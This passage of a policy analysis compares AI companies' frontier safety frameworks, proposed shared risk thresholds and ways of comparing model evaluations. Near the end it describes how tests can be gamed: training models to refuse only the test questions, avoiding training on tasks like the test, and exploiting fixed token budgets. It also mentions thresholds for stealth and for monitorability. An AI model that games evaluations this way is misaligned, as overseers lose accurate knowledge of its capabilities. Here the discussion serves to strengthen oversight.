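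### Scoring the frameworks instead

Another approach is to leave the findings aside and grade the companies' rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governance. For each company and criterion, the paper gives a score with quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so that others can check its judgements.

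Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43% on classifying known risks, the part most relevant to the companies' lists of domains. The researchers found the companies' reasons for leaving out risks weak, including OpenAI's thinly explained removal of persuasion. Most of the twelve scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept.

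The researchers acknowledge three limits. Companies may not do what they write down, the criteria check whether a commitment exists and not how good it is, and scoring involves judgement. The second limit matters most for comparing domains. A framework can earn a high mark for listing cyber attacks and explaining why, even if it sets the threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. The 20-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is therefore evidence of how well they explained their lists in 2025, not of which company protects the public better against any particular danger.

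Some of the scores also apply to outdated versions of the frameworks. Since the study came out, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, which scored highest, and Google DeepMind has revised its framework, while OpenAI's has not changed.

### Where comparison works better

Comparing how much the companies disclose is much easier than comparing how dangerous their models are. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies' disclosures in July 2025. For biological and chemical risks, it recorded more than ten evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, reported in high detail and with both human and AI baselines. The reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro was moderately detailed, and DeepSeek had published nothing for R1. A more recent project, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, turns the reports into trading cards so readers can compare the evidence and spot gaps. Companies that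 disclose more do better in such comparisons, which can be useful even if none of the five premises holds.

Comparing the models themselves requires giving them the same test, and public benchmarks come closest to this. The Michael Dukakis Institute lists results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, Claude Fable 5.1 65.0% and Claude Opus 5 63.6%. On the capability index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 65.7.

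Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, enough to distinguish some of these scores. If the scores are treated as independent, the 7.8-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.4-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 has an interval of about −1 to 4 points, so it could be due to chance. The labels "High" and "not reached" don't allow a comparison this precise.

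Tests of dangerous abilities are usually much smaller. By the same calculation, a gap of 7.8 points on 60 tasks instead of 2,500 would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

Shared benchmarks have other weaknesses. The tested versions may still not be comparable, because "with tools" can mean different tools and different amounts of computing power for each model. A benchmark also can't distinguish between models once they all score near 100%, and Astra already scored that high on the public exploit test. Scores on academic questions show little about biology or hacking in particular, so the best available comparisons are of general ability, for which none of the three companies has a threshold.

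Companies can have their own versions of a shared benchmark. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a heading that refers to an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", named after Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has an index called AECI, which is apparently Anthropic's version. If the two companies include different benchmarks, scores on their indexes cannot be compared. Readers can use each index to follow one company's progress, but Epoch AI's own index is better for comparing companies.

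Outside evaluators can solve most of these problems because they can keep a test secret and still give it to every company's model, with the same tools and number of attempts. For example, the study of political persuasion by Chen, Kalla and Le found that Anthropic's models were the most persuasive, which no reader could have learned from the companies' own reports.

Governments can test in more sensitive domains. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of results. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 includes testing by the institute and by METR, and Google describes independent testing of Argon for CBRN, cyber attacks and manipulation. Outside testing doesn't by itself make the two reports' results comparable, because the evaluators may have been different or had more time with one model, and each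 company decides how much of the work appears in its report. Results can be compared when one evaluator publishes them for several companies' models and describes the set-up it used for each.

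## Proposals for shared categories and thresholds

When one evaluator gives every company's model the same test, readers can compare the scores, but each company still decides which scores call for safeguards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola and colleagues propose sharing that decision too. They look for a common minimum threshold, which they call a floor, and a common way of measuring whether a model has crossed it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

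The proposals cover cyber attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, which they describe as the risks that the main companies track. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the proposed minimum cyber threshold would be a new obligation for it.

### A floor for cyber attacks

For cyber attacks and biological weapons, the researchers start from expected harm:

> extra harm per year = extra attacks × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

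They take the world's cybercrime to cost about $500 billion a year and divide it into ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, with 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of those would succeed:

> 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

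All ten kinds together come to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model. The total depends on how the company releases it.

| Release | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use the model online | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

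To bring the harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to limit criminals to about 1.5% of the access that public release gives them. The researchers chose $1 billion because California's law uses that figure, though the law applies it to damage from a single incident rather than a year's total.

They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. The starting figure of $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The low figure for vetted users depends on their assumption that vetting cuts low-skilled criminals' access by a factor of 1,000. Two methods of estimating the success rate for one kind of attack give 60% and 8.4%. They also leave out any benefit to defenders, although 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is strongest. If defenders offset three quarters of that part, the total would fall to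 $30.7 billion. The conclusion about public release holds under all these adjustments, but the one about vetted users may not.

The lowest floor is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on the dollar figures. A model crosses it if it ever completes the whole attack using at most 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). No model did this before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. The researchers also want higher floors for finding flaws without help and for breaking into hardened targets.

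Basing the floor on this change is sensible because the harm estimates are little help in deciding where to set it. The researchers estimate that a model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion a year in harm.

The rule does not prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. The researchers try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the exact method they use, one success in ten attempts puts it at about 0.25%. The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. The researchers want the number of attempts fixed in advance, but whoever chooses it still affects how easily a model crosses the threshold.

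The best argument for a shared cyber floor comes from April, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber capability High and added safeguards and a programme for vetted users. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so required no response. A shared floor would have required both companies to respond.

### Biology and AI research

The researchers could not set a floor for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from the first idea to avoiding detection, and multiply together the chances of success at each. Bad estimates for cyber attacks can be corrected using incident records, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for that. The researchers also found no biology test that covers the whole chain, leaves room for higher scores and is widely accepted. Anthropic's trials come closest. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied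 participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set as a signal. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the whole series may be noise.

They instead describe a future floor based on how much a model multiplies an attacker's overall chance of success. They would count only gains at the stages where a lack of materials and hands-on skill holds attackers back. Otherwise a model could cross the floor by multiplying a tiny chance of success. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the missing expert estimates.

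The companies already use similar wording for known weapons, but Anthropic's experience shows that agreeing on wording may achieve little. In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its threshold for known weapons. It also conceded that, taking the wording of its threshold for novel weapons at face value, "many models already" gave significant help. It reworded that threshold a month later.

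For automated AI research, the proposed floor is AI progress five times faster than trend for at least three months. An evaluator would measure a company's pace against its own earlier trend on a capability index, using models released at least three months apart. Mythos Preview fell well short, at 2.66 times the trend. It reached 3.29 times when measured against a more recent predecessor, but that model was only two months older, less than the required gap.

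The researchers picked fivefold because it is the least demanding of the companies' thresholds, so all three have in effect accepted it already. This makes it easy to agree on but weak as a minimum standard. Even the top of METR's October range for Anthropic falls well short of fivefold, although Anthropic has told regulators that it met its own threshold.

Using each company's own trend also means that companies improving at the same rate can be treated differently. Suppose two companies both now gain 45 index points a year, but one used to gain 8 and the other 16. The first is at 5.6 times its trend and has crossed the floor, while the second is at 2.8 times and has not. An industry-wide trend, which the researchers mention as an alternative, would treat them alike. The researchers also admit that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing the floor.

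No authority could currently enforce these proposals. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a shared minimum standard.

### Starting from what the policies share

METR's survey of the twelve published policies identifies nine recurring elements, which may be an easier place to begin. All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine policies have capability thresholds, eight have conditions for halting development, and seven promise tests that draw out a model's full ability. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each contain all nine elements, as do those of Meta, Microsoft and G42.

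A standard that required the nine elements would be weak because these six companies would not have to change anything to meet it. METR credits both OpenAI and Google DeepMind with conditions for halting development, but only OpenAI promises an outright halt. METR's count also dates from December 2025, before Anthropic made its promises to delay depend largely on its competitors. The elements would be more useful as a checklist for smaller developers, some of whose policies have no thresholds.

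The twelve lists in the survey also differ widely. Biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research are the most common threats, but NVIDIA's list includes unlawful discrimination and Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation. Before agreeing on a single list, companies would have to decide whether it should cover only catastrophes.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks the public should help decide how much risk is acceptable. It would therefore be sensible for public bodies to set the level of harm and for the industry to define the categories, since its staff know the tests. Standards organisations and auditors could then check the results. Anthropic suggests that these groups review safety arguments under voluntary arrangements until governments take over. California's legislature has passed two bills that would help, one to designate qualified independent assessors and the other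 to register AI auditors.

### The companies' own calls for shared standards

In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic proposes shared thresholds, but it prescribes the argument a developer must make rather than the test. It admits that companies may have very different views of what a good argument looks like. It therefore wants third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, and it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

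Anthropic says that credible shared rules would also reduce the security each company needs, because companies bound by them would not have to guard their model weights against theft by one another.

Anthropic also needs comparable reports to keep its promises about competitors, because it expects it will often not know enough to judge whether their safety arguments are strong.

OpenAI has moved towards shared rules over the past year. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for the leading developers to agree on safety principles. By September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, was asking in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory US regulation based on capabilities, with common tests and shared rules for when development should slow or stop. Lehane also wants developers to start on voluntary standards at once, beginning with model monitoring.

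In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means roughly that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though this helps competitors.

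Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that it was the right measure for pacing development, but preferred it to computing power because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Perplexity can't replace a list of domains. OpenAI proposes to measure the base model, before the training that teaches it to use tools or write exploits, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to attack a hospital's network. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. Perplexity would be more useful as a trigger for testing. If a new model improved on the last one's perplexity by an agreed amount, the company would have to run the full set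 of domain tests.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could loosen as safety methods improve, and that each step past a threshold require proof of adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's post didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh on a first proposal, but nobody could yet break these limits because OpenAI hasn't put a number on them.

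### One list or several

A single list would close gaps like the one that opened in April only if it covered many hazards. Negotiators tend to agree on what everyone already accepts, and the three companies currently share thresholds for only two hazards. Anterola and colleagues cover three hazards and leave out manipulation and misalignment. A short list could even widen the gaps if it led Google DeepMind to drop the entries that the other two companies lack.

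Comparing reports depends on measuring risks in the same way, which doesn't require identical lists of risk categories. Comparability is therefore a weaker argument for a single list than it seems.

A stronger reason for a shared list is competition. All three companies take account of what their rivals do, and two of them may relax their protections in response. If a minimum standard bound everyone, no company could cite a careless competitor as a reason to go below it. But a company with stricter rules might cite the minimum as a reason to loosen them. If regulators adopted the fivefold rule for AI research, Anthropic would find it harder to explain to investors why it acted at twofold.

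However, early agreement can lock in the wrong categories, and Anthropic's history is good evidence of this. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a rule that evaluators use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and a requirement to test every three months. By October 2024 Anthropic had dropped or loosened all three, partly because frequent testing left less time to test well. If the whole industry had adopted that policy as a standard, every company would have had to agree before anyone could correct it.

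Lehane answers that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place". That is true in principle, but shared rules change more slowly than private ones. The texts that Anterola and colleagues compare were already out of date on publication day, because Google DeepMind had replaced its framework in April and Anthropic had since reworded two thresholds. Slower change is also a protection, since Anthropic could not have reworded its research threshold twice in four months if it had needed OpenAI's consent.

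Separate lists also make gaps easier to see. Because Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, OpenAI's removal of its persuasion category appears to need a justification, which it would not if every company had dropped the category together. At present, though, no company has to explain the difference.

Companies can also train for common tests. A company could teach its model to refuse the questions on a refusal test and little else. On a test for a capability threshold, a company may prefer a low score, so it could avoid training on tasks that resemble the test. It could also rely on the test's fixed token budget, because success on the network attack keeps rising as models get more tokens. A model that never succeeds with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion. Evaluators can reduce these problems by keeping the test private, changing it often and testing at more than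 one budget.

### Separate lists with a published mapping

The arguments for sharing are strongest for measurement and the arguments against are strongest for categories, which suggests a middle course. Each company would keep its own list, publish a mapping from the other companies' entries to its own, and take part in a few shared tests. Filled in from the current documents, part of OpenAI's mapping might look like this:

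| Another company's entry | OpenAI's nearest entry | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical, Critical | OpenAI asks whether the model enables an expert; Anthropic asks whether it replaces one |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | None | Rules on use and model behaviour, with no threshold |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | Research Categories | No threshold |

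The blank entries in the mapping would be the most useful part, because the company would have to explain each one. It would also have to update the mapping whenever it or another company changed a threshold, perhaps within the 30 days that California allows for publishing changes to a framework.

Anthropic would have to explain why it has no threshold for cyber attacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons, and point to the compliance document that covers these risks. It would also have to state its baseline for known weapons and publish enough of the evidence on its pace of research for an outsider to repeat the calculation.

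In its mapping, OpenAI would have to state which of its five criteria are not met by persuasion and by radiological weapons. It would also have to define a Critical standard for safeguards and show how its new stages of research, internal use and release relate to its three Tracked Categories.

Google DeepMind's framework has the most complete list of risk categories, but its capability levels are the vaguest. To clarify them, it would need to give one example on each side of the line between significant and severe harm, put a figure on "substantially accelerating", and state whether additional harm is net of what defenders gain. Its reports should also state plainly whether the model has reached each level.

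All three companies would have to publish the same details for each shared test, including the safeguards in force, the number of attempts, the token budget and the software around the model. The simulated network attack could already serve as one such test, and a public capability index could track the pace of research. Until biology has a suitable test, the companies could at least report the size of each trial, the tools the control group had and how many people in each group succeeded.

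A company that writes its own mapping will be tempted to make itself look good, so an outside organisation should check it. METR's table of threats is already a rough version, though it gives little more than their names. The mapping would require few resources and would make it easier to see when a company loosens a threshold, because the company would have to update its stated comparison with other companies' thresholds. It would not remove the competitive pressure to loosen thresholds, because only a minimum standard binding every developer could do that.
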